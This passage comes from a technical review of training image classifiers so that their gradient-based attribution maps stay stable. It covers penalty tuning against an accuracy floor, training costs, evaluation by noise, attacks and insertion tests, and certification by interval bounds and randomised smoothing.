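4. Try one or two strengths between the last one that met the floor and the first one that missed it.
5. Retrain the two or three best settings with more seeds, and keep the steadiest one whose mean accuracy meets the floor.
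6. Measure accuracy and stability once more, on images that played no part in the choice.

Joo and colleagues applied their limit to test accuracy, so they chose the settings on the same images they used to report results. This makes the reported scores slightly better than they would be on new images.

Losing one percentage point of accuracy also increases errors proportionally more in a more accurate network. Going from 94% to 93% raises the number of errors by a sixth, while going from 79% to 78% raises it by about a twentieth. A more accurate network may therefore need a tighter limit on lost accuracy.

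The rule can also select a network whose attribution maps are stable but unfaithful. When a very strong cosine term collapsed the maps to edges, they stayed very similar under noise but scored poorly when Joo and colleagues used them to decide which pixels to restore first. The rule should therefore require a minimum score on such a faithfulness test as well as the accuracy floor.

### The 2020 sweep on CIFAR-10

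The appendix of Dombrowski and colleagues' *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists enough networks to try the procedure on. The table shows two sweeps of ζ, both with Softplus at β = 10. The correlation is again between plain-gradient maps before and after adding noise at the 2.5% level.

| ζ | Accuracy, no weight decay | Correlation | Hessian norm | Accuracy, weight decay 5e-4 | Correlation | Hessian norm |
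|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.61% | 0.34 | 503.6 | 88.84% | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| 1e-7 | 85.65% | 0.60 | 56.8 | 88.96% | 0.62 | 35.5 |
| 1e-6 | 85.74% | 0.73 | 21.5 | 88.24% | 0.73 | 17.7 |
| 1e-5 | 85.56% | 0.84 | 8.5 | 87.61% | 0.83 | 7.3 |
| 1e-4 | 84.12% | 0.90 | 3.2 | 86.54% | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| 1e-3 | 82.40% | 0.94 | 1.2 | 84.80% | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 1e-2 | 80.07% | 0.94 | 0.4 | 82.72% | 0.90 | 0.4 |

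Without weight decay, raising ζ from 0 to 1e-5 increased the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84 and lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points, or five of the 10,000 test images. Further increases lowered accuracy more and improved the correlation less. The step to 1e-4 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and raised the correlation by 0.06, and the step to 1e-3 lowered accuracy by another 1.7 points and raised the correlation by 0.04. The last step lowered accuracy by 2.3 points without raising the correlation. With a limit of one point on the accuracy loss, the minimum acceptable accuracy is 84.61% and the procedure selects ζ = 1e-5.

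A logarithmic grid makes sense for ζ because, without weight decay, each tenfold increase from 1e-7 onwards divided the Hessian norm by a similar factor, between 2.5 and 2.8. A linear grid would put most of the runs where accuracy is already falling.

The sweeps also suggest a starting point for the penalty strength. At ζ = 1e-7, the networks trained with and without weight decay both already became clearly steadier. Applied at that strength to networks trained without it, the penalty would add roughly 0.03 per image to the loss for the network without weight decay and 0.001 for the one with it.

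The choice of ζ also depends on the noise level. At 0.5% noise, the correlation without weight decay was 0.97 for ζ = 1e-6 and 0.99 for every ζ from 1e-4 upwards, so tests at that level alone would give little reason to go beyond 1e-6.

### Weight decay changes which network the rule selects

With weight decay of 5e-4, accuracy starts 3.2 points higher, which raises the accuracy floor to 87.84%. The procedure then selects ζ = 1e-6, with a correlation of 0.73. At ζ = 1e-5, the network with weight decay is two points more accurate than the one without it, and its maps are almost exactly as stable, but the procedure rejects it because of the higher floor. Comparing only the two selected networks could therefore wrongly suggest that weight decay makes the maps less stable.

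The accuracy loss of 0.05 points in the first sweep is therefore misleading, because the resulting network is 3.3 points less accurate than an ordinary Softplus network with weight decay. This is why the procedure tunes the ordinary network before fixing the accuracy floor, and why every method in a comparison should have the same floor.

If the accuracy floor were 84.61% for both sweeps, the best network with weight decay would be the one at ζ = 1e-3, with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the best network without it. The advantage disappears at lower accuracies. Near 82.5%, the network without weight decay reaches 0.94 and the one with it reaches 0.90. A user who needs very stable maps and can accept that accuracy might be better off without weight decay.

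The softness of the activation, set by β, hardly needs tuning when training includes a Hessian penalty. Lowering β makes the attribution maps of an unpenalised network more stable. But with weight decay of 5e-4 and ζ = 1e-5, the correlation was 0.82 or 0.83 for all four values of β, while accuracy fell from 87.61% at β = 10 to 85.56% at β = 0.5. It seems reasonable to fix β at 5 or 10 and use the tuning runs for ζ.

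### One run per setting is not enough

Dombrowski and colleagues trained 120 networks with the Hessian penalty, one for each combination of ζ, β and weight decay. The settings can't explain some of the results. With weight decay of 1e-2 and β = 10, accuracy was 80.4% at ζ = 0, 64.4% at 1e-7 and 79.8% at 1e-6. A penalty that lowers accuracy by 16 points at one strength would not lower it by less than one point at ten times that strength, so something probably went wrong in the run at 1e-7. Similarly, with weight decay of 5e-4 and β = 0.5, accuracy dropped to 78.1% at one value of ζ but was 85.4% and 85.8% at the values on either side.

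Smaller errors matter when a result is close to the floor. The network with β = 5, weight decay of 5e-4 and ζ = 1e-5 reached 87.75% accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83. It missed the floor of 87.84% by nine test images, and the best network that met the floor had a correlation of 0.73. The nine-image gap is well within the noise, because an accuracy near 88% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.3 points from the choice of images alone, although some of this cancels when both networks are tested on the same images.

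Accuracy also varies between random seeds. If its standard deviation across seeds were 0.3 points, the difference between two three-seed averages would have a standard error of about 0.25 points. That is precise enough to enforce a one-point limit, but not to distinguish 87.75% from 87.84%. Checking individual runs also helps, because one failure like the 64.4% above would lower a three-run average by about five points.

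Dombrowski and colleagues also aimed to train their networks to similar accuracy, for at most 200 epochs, and did no further tuning. If they stopped some runs once accuracy was high enough, the flat part of the sweep could understate how much the penalty lowers accuracy.

### Why a training step takes longer

Counting matrix multiplications gives a rough idea of how much longer a training step takes. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, a backward pass to the pixels also takes about one, since each layer multiplies once by its transposed weights. A backward pass to the weights takes two, because each layer needs a second product to compute the gradient for its own weights. An ordinary training step, with a forward pass and a backward pass to the weights, therefore takes three units.

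The same reasoning applies to a computation that contains backward passes. Differentiating it with respect to the pixels takes about as much compute as the computation itself, and differentiating it with respect to the weights takes twice as much.

- The ℓ2-plus-cosine loss needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels at the image and at its neighbour, which makes four units. The final backward pass costs two for the ordinary loss and four for the neighbour's gradient. The total is 10 units, or 3.3 ordinary steps.
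- The Hessian penalty needs one forward pass, one backward pass for the gradient and two units for the product Hv. Differentiating these four units with respect to the weights costs eight more, so the total is 12 units, or 4 ordinary steps.
- Image-gradient alignment needs the gradients of two logits, so its training term takes three units to compute. Each step of its inner attack differentiates that term with respect to the pixels, for a total of six. With three attack steps and a weight update of about 12 units, it comes to 30 units, or 10 ordinary steps.

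Joo and colleagues measured training time and memory in 2022. The table gives both as multiples of the values for ordinary training. For ATEX, the method that trains on another network's predictions, they measured only the last of its three stages.

| Training | Estimated time | Small network, CIFAR-10: time, memory | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: time, memory | ResNet-18, ImageNet-100: time, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
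| Hessian penalty | 4.0 | 4.25, 4.36 | 8.95, 6.62 | 13.88, 4.06 |
| ℓ2 plus cosine | 3.3 | 2.75, 2.64 | 4.10, 2.65 | 4.94, 2.19 |
| ATEX, last stage | – | 2.25, 2.81 | 2.22, 3.16 | – |
| Image-gradient alignment | 10 | 31.0, 6.55 | 26.45, 6.74 | – |

For the small network, the count predicts quite well how long training takes with the Hessian penalty and with the two-term loss. It also roughly explains why treating one gradient as a constant made training about 25% faster, since differentiating that gradient as well would raise the count from ten units to twelve.

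For the Hessian penalty on ResNet-18, the measured times are two to three times the estimate from the count. Joo and colleagues don't break the times down, but a likely reason is that standard software has fast, specialised routines for first derivatives and slower, general ones for higher derivatives. The Hessian penalty requires differentiating the network three times, twice with respect to the pixels and once with respect to the weights, while the two-term loss requires differentiating it only twice. Mehrpanah and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. Training with the gradient-norm penalty took about four times as long as ordinary training, although by the same count each step should take only twice as long.

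Alignment took about three times as long as estimated. It may have used more attack steps than the estimate assumed, each of which takes as long as two ordinary steps, or the higher derivatives may have been slow to compute.

Memory use depends mainly on how many intermediate results the program must keep for the final backward pass. An ordinary step needs one set. The two-term loss needs about three, from the two forward passes and the neighbour's backward pass, and the Hessian penalty needs about four. On the small network, alignment takes 31 times as long but only 6.55 times the memory, because the program can discard each attack step's results before starting the next.

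Memory is a harder limit than time. If a network already fills a graphics card's memory, it cannot be trained with a Hessian penalty at the same batch size. Splitting each batch into smaller parts and adding up their gradients reduces the memory needed, but it takes even more time and changes the statistics that batch normalisation computes.

### The cost of the whole search

The time needed to search for a penalty strength depends on the number of runs as well as the time per step. On ImageNet-100, testing six strengths of the Hessian penalty with three seeds each would take as long as 250 ordinary training runs. The two-term loss is almost three times as fast per run, but it has two strengths to tune. A grid of four values for each, also with three seeds, would take as long as 237 ordinary runs, so the extra runs cancel nearly all of the time saved. Joo and colleagues themselves list the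 need to tune several settings as a limitation.

Running each setting with one seed, then adding two more seeds for the two best settings, reduces the Hessian search to 10 runs, equivalent to about 139 ordinary ones. For the two-term loss, one could tune the ℓ2 strength first, then the cosine strength while holding the ℓ2 strength fixed. Trying six ℓ2 strengths and four cosine strengths, plus the extra seeds, would be equivalent to about 69 ordinary runs. This could miss a better combination because the two terms interact.

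### Accuracy costs across studies

The published accuracy costs vary widely. The table compares each method with ordinary training in the same study.

| Study | Training | Data and network | Ordinary | With the method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018 | Curvature penalty | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 81.2% | −13.7 |
| Singh and colleagues, 2019 | Image-gradient alignment | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 89.8% | −5.5 |
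| Joo and colleagues, 2022 | Image-gradient alignment | CIFAR-10, small network | 86.8% | 86.3% | −0.5 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, 2020 | Hessian penalty, ζ = 1e-5, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, small network | 88.8% | 87.6% | −1.2 |
| Joo and colleagues, 2022 | Hessian penalty | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 93.3% | −0.7 |
| Joo and colleagues, 2022 | Hessian penalty | ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 79.0% | 78.9% | −0.1 |
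| Joo and colleagues, 2022 | ℓ2 plus cosine | ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 79.0% | 78.0% | −1.0 |
| Joo and colleagues, 2022 | ATEX | CIFAR-10, small network | 86.8% | 88.0% | +1.2 |
| Mehrpanah and colleagues, 2026 | Gradient-norm penalty | Imagenette, ResNet-50 | 77% | 84% | +7 |

These differences come more from how researchers chose the strength than from the methods. Joo and colleagues rejected any setting that lost more than a point of accuracy, which kept their losses small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted predictions to withstand strong attacks and accepted a much larger drop. Alignment lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in one study and 0.5 in another, although the networks also differed. A claim that a method barely affects accuracy is therefore of little use unless it also gives the stability reached at that accuracy.

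The comparison in the ImageNet-100 rows is also uneven. The network trained with the two-term loss lost the full one point of accuracy allowed, while the one trained with the Hessian penalty lost a tenth of a point. Perhaps the next Hessian penalty strength on the grid reduced accuracy too much or made the maps no steadier. A finer grid might have found a Hessian network with steadier maps within the limit. The published gap in similarity under noise may therefore be too large, though a finer grid would probably not have closed it completely.

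### When a penalty raises accuracy

A penalty can raise accuracy if the ordinary network overfits, meaning it fits details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. Overfitting is more likely when there are few training images, the network is trained from scratch, or the baseline has little other regularisation. The 2020 networks without weight decay were overfitting, since moderate weight decay made them more accurate.

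In these experiments, the Hessian penalty made attribution maps steadier but did little to reduce overfitting, so it was a poor substitute for weight decay. Without weight decay, none of the penalised networks exceeded 86.3% accuracy at any tested values of β and ζ. The penalty's largest gain at β = 5 was 0.7 points, from a single run. With weight decay of 5e-4 and β = 10, the largest gain was 0.1 points.

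Much of the seven-point gain on Imagenette probably comes from the weak baseline described earlier. Mehrpanah and colleagues list the learning rate as a setting to tune for every method except the unregularised one, and raising the learning rate produced most of the gain without any penalty. Imagenette is also small, with fewer than 10,000 training images.

Joo and colleagues attribute ATEX's gain to distillation. ATEX's attribution maps were barely more stable, so the gain isn't evidence that smooth gradients help a classifier.

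None of the figures in this comparison comes from fine-tuning a large pretrained model, and the largest dataset is ImageNet-100, with about 130,000 training images. In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues still listed ImageNet and pretrained transformers as future work. A pretrained model has usually been trained on far more data, so a penalty has less overfitting to correct, and a gain like the one on Imagenette seems unlikely. The loss in accuracy is harder to guess, because fine-tuning has to reduce curvature that the model acquired during pretraining, some of which may be useful for its predictions.

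## Testing whether attributions are robust and still informative

A low penalty value doesn't prove that a network's attribution maps are steady, and steady maps can still be useless. Testing whether the maps are both steady and useful takes five steps. The noise test comes first because it takes little compute, and if a network fails it, the adversarial attack can be skipped.

| Order | Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
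|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similarity under random noise | the average change in the map | the few directions in which the map changes fastest |
| 2 | Attribution attack with the prediction held fixed | the largest change that a search finds | larger changes that the search overlooks |
| 3 | Top-k overlap after the attack | how many highlighted features stay highlighted | how far the others moved |
| 4 | Insertion or deletion | whether the network responds to the highlighted features | artefacts of showing the network half-erased images |
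| 5 | Comparison with a map that ignores the input | whether the map depends on the image | maps that depend on the image but not on the network |

As noted earlier, each result also needs the accuracy of the network that produced the maps beside it.

### Noise tests and attacks

In a 2022 noise test, Joo and colleagues drew ten random perturbations per image at each of three noise levels and averaged the similarity between the clean and noisy maps. This average is a poor measure of what happens in the few directions where the gradient changes fastest.

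Taking the worst result from several random perturbations barely helps. The sensitivity score that Yeh and colleagues used in 2019, which *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) calls Max-Sensitivity, takes the largest change in the attribution map over 50 random perturbations. Suppose a map changes only when the image moves in one particular direction. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the best-aligned of 50 random steps will typically have about 0.6% of its length in that direction, whereas an attacker can put the whole step there.

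The 2022 results on ImageNet-100 show how badly the noise test can rank attribution methods. The table covers three methods applied to the same ResNet-18 with standard training. The insertion scores come from the pixel-restoring test described earlier.

| Attribution method | Similarity under noise | Insertion, clean | Insertion, attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.790 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 10.0 |
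| Guided backpropagation | 0.909 | 49.1 | 34.0 | 15.1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.948 | 50.1 | 35.3 | 14.8 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation produced the most stable maps under noise, but the attack lowered their score more than it lowered the plain gradient's. This is partly because their score was higher to begin with and had further to fall, but the relative drop was also larger, at 30% compared with 25% for the plain gradient.

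The attack has to search for the kind of change that a user would notice. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* shows two altered maps of one image. The map closer to the original kept only 36% of its top 50 pixels, while the more distant one kept 92%. Maximising distance would therefore favour the more distant map, even though that change is harmless. An attacker who must also keep all the class probabilities nearly constant usually has less room to change the map.

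*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects that attack-based measures depend on the model's own adversarial robustness, and proposes comparing the attribution maps of inputs that the model treats as similar. The objection is fair when ranking attribution methods on a fixed model. It has less force here because smooth training changes the model and should improve its behaviour under small input changes.

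### Attacks that have no second derivatives to follow

An attack can also fail for a technical reason and make a fragile network look robust. The attacker wants to know how the dissimilarity D between the maps responds to a small change in the image x′. For the plain gradient, the chain rule gives

∂D/∂x′ = H(x′) · ∂D/∂I,

where I is the map and H the input Hessian. In a ReLU network the Hessian of a logit is zero wherever it exists, so the attack's step is zero. The search returns the image it started from, and the tester records a similarity of 1. If the attack starts from a random nearby point, it stays there and amounts to a single draw of noise. With gradient times input the attack does move, because the input appears in the formula, but it still has no information about the kinks.

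For example, the two-unit network introduced at the start has gradient w₂ at (0, −0.05), and an attacker wants w₁, the gradient at (0, 0.05). On the ReLU network, the attacker's step is zero. In a Softplus copy with β = 10, the Hessian at (0, −0.05) is about 2.4 times the identity matrix, so the step that brings the map closer to w₁ has the direction w₁ − w₂, which points straight up to the point the attacker needs. The tester evaluates the final point on the original network and finds that the gradient has turned by 90 degrees.

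The copy has to be smooth enough. With β = 1,000, the same Hessian is about 4 × 10⁻¹³ times the identity, which single-precision arithmetic may round to zero. But with a very small β, the copy no longer resembles the network under test. The attack is therefore worth running with several values of β.

Mehrpanah and colleagues attack through the log-probability, which avoids the zero step without a copy but can still miss a kink. If the two-unit network is a two-class classifier with logits g(x) and 0, the Hessian of the log-probability at (0, −0.05) is a multiple of w₂w₂ᵀ, so every step runs along w₂. Such a step leaves w₁·x unchanged and never switches the first unit on. If the attacker compares maps scaled to length 1, the step is zero, because the gradient's direction is constant inside the region. With ten classes, the steps available in one linear region span at most nine dimensions.

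The safest course is to run the attack both ways, check every result on the original network, and keep the worst result for each image. A working attack should also do at least as much damage as random noise of the same size and succeed against an ordinary network that earlier attacks have fooled.

### When highlighted pixels shift slightly

Top-k overlap can make a map look less robust than it is, because it counts a pixel as lost whether the highlight moved by one pixel or to the other side of the image. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) trace part of the reported fragility to measures that penalise small local shifts too heavily. They propose measures that account for pixel location.

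Suppose a map's top three pixels lie in one row, at columns 10, 12 and 14, and noise moves them to columns 11, 13 and 15. The overlap is zero, although anyone comparing the maps would see the same spot. If pixels up to one position apart count as matches, the overlap is 100%.

Such tolerance also raises the score that unrelated maps get by chance. If two maps of a 32 × 32 image each highlight 100 random pixels, about 10% of the highlighted pixels match exactly, and about 59% match with a tolerance of one pixel in every direction. Interpreting a tolerant score therefore requires knowing its chance level. A strict and a tolerant score together are more useful than either alone. A low strict score with a high tolerant one suggests local reshuffling, whereas an attack that moves the highlight to another object should lower both.

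Kamath and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes attributions more robust on small datasets, but that this advantage disappears on larger ones. This seems to conflict with the 2020 ImageNet test by Wang and colleagues, in which the adversarially trained network kept far more of its top features under attack. The choice of measure may explain some of the conflict.

### The insertion test

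Stability tests compare maps only with each other. Testing whether a map identifies pixels that the network uses requires changing those pixels and measuring the effect on the output. As *SAM* (2020) explains, the deletion test sets pixels to zero in descending order of attribution. If the map is right, the class probability should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly if the map is right.

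Joo and colleagues restore the image from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points and average the true class's probability over all the steps. In the version under attack, the attacked image determines only the order of restoration, so the score measures how much the attack has damaged the ranking.

Suppose an image has four pixels, A to D. On a blank image, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.10. Restoring A raises that probability by 0.40, restoring B by 0.30 and restoring C by 0.10. Restoring D doesn't change it.

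| Order of restoring | 0 pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean map: A, B, C, D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Attacked map: C, A, D, B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Average over all orders | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The attack lowers the score from 0.64 to 0.48. The last row shows that the attacked map is slightly worse than a random order, which a reader could not tell from the score of 0.48 alone.

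A random-order score matters even more when comparing two networks, because some networks recognise half-restored images better than others and would score higher with any pixel order. The loss that combines the cosine and ℓ2 terms may have raised clean insertion scores by producing better maps, or by making the network cope better with missing pixels. Subtracting each network's own random-order score would separate these explanations, but the main results of Joo and colleagues don't include random-order scores. Their attacked scores are also not comparable across architectures, because the attack could change each pixel value by 4 levels on the small network and by only 2 on the ResNet-18.

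A more direct test is to plant a known pattern in the data and check whether the attributions reveal it. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, did this with two financial datasets, Adult and German Credit. They gave positive labels to a random share of the majority group and negative labels to the same share of the minority group, so that a sensitive attribute helped to predict the label. They then measured the fraction of total attribution that fell on that attribute. The attributions of networks trained with their own method, described below, revealed the planted bias much more readily than those of the other networks. However, the test is reliable only if the altered labels actually bias the network, and on German Credit one of the two fairness measures showed no clear sign that they had made it more biased.

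### Steady maps that carry no information

When Joo and colleagues made the cosine term too strong, they got maps that highlighted edges whatever the input. These maps were steady under noise but had low insertion scores, so only the later tests can detect the problem. The cosine term rewards any map that keeps its direction between neighbouring inputs, whether or not the map reflects how the network classifies the image.

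A constant map is the extreme case. It has a similarity of 1 under any noise, and no attack can change its top features. Comparing the network's maps with maps that ignore the input therefore gives a floor for the informative part of the testing:

- The insertion score should clearly exceed that of a fixed map, such as the network's average map over many images.
- Maps of unrelated images should differ much more than maps of the same image with and without noise. If the similarity is 0.93 under noise but 0.90 between unrelated images, noise similarity covers only 30% of the distance from 0.90 to 1. If unrelated images have a similarity of 0.10, the figure is 92%.
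- Maps for different classes should differ on the same image. This catches logit gradients that a function shared by all the classes dominates.
- The map should beat an ordinary edge filter in the insertion test. An edge filter's output varies from image to image, so a comparison between images wouldn't expose a network whose maps merely trace outlines.

### The half-moons experiment

When a model has only two input features, a researcher can plot the function that each training method produces. Wicker and colleagues used the half-moons dataset, in which two classes form interlocking crescents. They trained classifiers with their own method, an ℓ2 penalty on the input gradient, or a Hessian penalty, and drew the decision boundaries at increasing penalty strengths.

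All three methods smoothed the boundary. The first two also made the classifier locally linear, so the gradient stayed nearly constant within a neighbourhood. The Hessian penalty made the boundary smooth but not linear. A function whose Hessian is zero everywhere is linear, but the penalty measures the Hessian only at the training points, so the function can still bend between them. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the methods were compared by looking at plots. The authors also point out that nobody would use the strongest settings in practice, because a linear classifier can't separate the crescents well.

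They also plot a classifier they trained to have certifiably robust predictions. It did not become linear either, and they mark a region where its input gradient may mislead a user. That warning applies to training for robust predictions, which keeps the label constant around each point but still lets the gradient change direction. They don't make the same claim about the Hessian penalty.

### Bounding the gradient over a whole region

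An attack can prove that a map is fragile but not that it is robust, because a better search might succeed. A certificate supplies that proof by limiting how far the map can change for every input in a region. Wicker and colleagues compute one with interval bound propagation:

1. Replace each input value xᵢ by the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε.
2. Pass the intervals forward through the network to get a lower and an upper limit for the input to every unit.
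3. Turn these limits into limits on each unit's slope. A ReLU that is certainly on has slope 1, one that is certainly off has slope 0, and any other has a slope between 0 and 1.
4. Pass the slope intervals backwards through the layers, multiplying them by the weights, to get an interval for each entry of the input gradient.

The resulting box contains every gradient that any input in the region can produce. In the two-unit network at (0, −0.1), the input to the first unit is about −0.071. With ε = 0.04 it can rise to at most −0.014, so the first unit stays off. By symmetry the second stays on, and the gradient is exactly (0.71, −0.71) throughout the region. With ε = 0.06 either unit could switch, so the box widens to 0 to 1.41 in the first entry and −0.71 to 0.71 in the second. The method therefore detects the nearby kink, which the Hessian at the image cannot reveal.

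The box can be larger than necessary because interval arithmetic treats units as if they could switch independently. In this example, no point in the region has the first unit on and the second off, so the second entry ranges only from −0.71 to 0. In a deep network, the excess width builds up from layer to layer.

To certify an image against any change, the method finds the gradient in the box farthest from the current one and checks that the distance between them is below a threshold. To rule out a particular target map, it checks that even the gradient in the box closest to the target is too far from it. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as four forward passes. The bounds are differentiable, so training can add the box's total width, multiplied by a penalty strength, to the loss.

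The 2022 experiments used small networks. The networks for the financial data had two layers of 256 units, and those for the 28 × 28 pixel medical images had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the output.

| Data | Loss of accuracy from certified training |
|---|---|
| Adult, German Credit | none |
| MNIST | about 2% for every 0.01 added to the training ε |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 3% |
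| DermaMNIST (skin conditions) | 5% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 20% |

On the financial data, the attacker tried to push gender into the five features with the largest attributions. The certified networks resisted best, and only they had a proof of robustness. But certified training has an advantage in this comparison because it minimises the bound that the certificate uses. On PneumoniaMNIST, the ordinary network withstood the attack well, yet the method could not certify it. Either the attack was too weak or the bound was too loose, and the experiment doesn't show which, so a missing certificate is not evidence that a map is fragile.

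Among the other training methods, an ℓ2 penalty on the gradient at noisy neighbours of each image gave the best certificates on MNIST and PneumoniaMNIST, ahead of the Hessian penalty. These certificates were for smaller perturbations than in the main tests. Shorter gradients probably explain some of the ℓ2 penalty's advantage, because the certificate measures squared distance, which depends on the gradient's length. Wicker and colleagues also derive a looser bound for cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on length.

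The method can't yet certify the larger networks discussed so far. It doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, both of which a standard ResNet uses, and for a network like VGG-16 the bounds accumulate too much slack to be useful.

### Certificates for large networks

Later methods work on ImageNet models by certifying a smoothed attribution map instead of the original one. Randomised smoothing computes the map for many noisy copies of the input and combines them into one that provably changes slowly as the input changes. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* limits how much the map as a whole can change. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately.

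They reduce a map to two values, 1 for the top K% of pixels and 0 for the rest, and compute it for 100 noisy copies of the image. If a statistical test shows that a pixel would get the same value in more than a fraction τ of all such copies, it keeps that value for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. For the other pixels the method abstains. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. The guarantee is statistical, with a confidence of 99.9%, whereas interval bounds hold with certainty.

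The method only requires computing attribution maps, so it works on any network. Anani and colleagues applied it to five ImageNet classifiers, including a ResNet-152 and a vision transformer, with 100 images. But the region is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.10 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. An attack that changes every value by 2 levels moves the image about 30 times as far.

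When attribution maps were computed at the input pixels, the certification method abstained almost everywhere for the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. It certified many more pixels for layer-wise relevance propagation, and most for RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output responds. These tests used standard classifiers. Running the same test on a network before and after smooth training would show whether the training helps.

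One of their results supports the same conclusion as the edge maps. Gradient maps computed at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18 formed an almost constant grid, and the method certified nearly all of it. To test whether the maps located the right object, the researchers joined four images of different classes into one picture and counted how many of the certified top pixels fell on the image of the chosen class. The grid did no better than chance. Yet deleting its top pixels sharply lowered the network's confidence, probably because a grid of missing pixels disrupts any image. The grid would have passed both a stability test and a deletion test, and only the four-image test showed that it didn't locate the object.

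In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still described randomised smoothing as a partial answer and tight bounds as an open problem.

### What the model's owner can still do

The opening credit example showed that smooth training can't stop a model's owner from manipulating its attributions. These tests may not reveal the manipulation either. Wicker and colleagues describe a 2019 attack in which Heo, Joo and Moon altered a network's weights so that its attribution maps highlighted the wrong features across many inputs while its predictions stayed accurate.

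Suppose a lender's data has one column for sex and another for form of address, and the two always match. The lender's model uses sex directly, so its gradient is 1 for sex and 0 for address. The lender now adds (address − sex) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradient becomes 0 for sex and 1 for address. Because the added term is linear, it leaves the Hessian unchanged, and tests that use noise or attacks don't detect it. A deletion test even supports the false attribution, because when a tester changes one column at a time, only address affects the altered model's score.

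Interval bounds can also cover changes to the weights. On the medical images, Wicker and colleagues certified some networks against any change of up to 2.5% in each weight. This protects a finished model against slight tampering, but not against its owner, who can choose any weights. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that some network outside the certified range will always have a corrupted gradient.

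In 2020, Anders and colleagues proposed changing the attribution instead, by keeping only the part that lies along directions in which real data vary. In the lender's data, sex and address always change together, so this projection turns both the unmanipulated attribution (1, 0) and the manipulated one (0, 1) into (½, ½). The lender's manipulation then has no effect, and sex receives half of the score. The projection requires a reliable description of how real data vary, which is easy to get for two matching columns but much harder for photographs.
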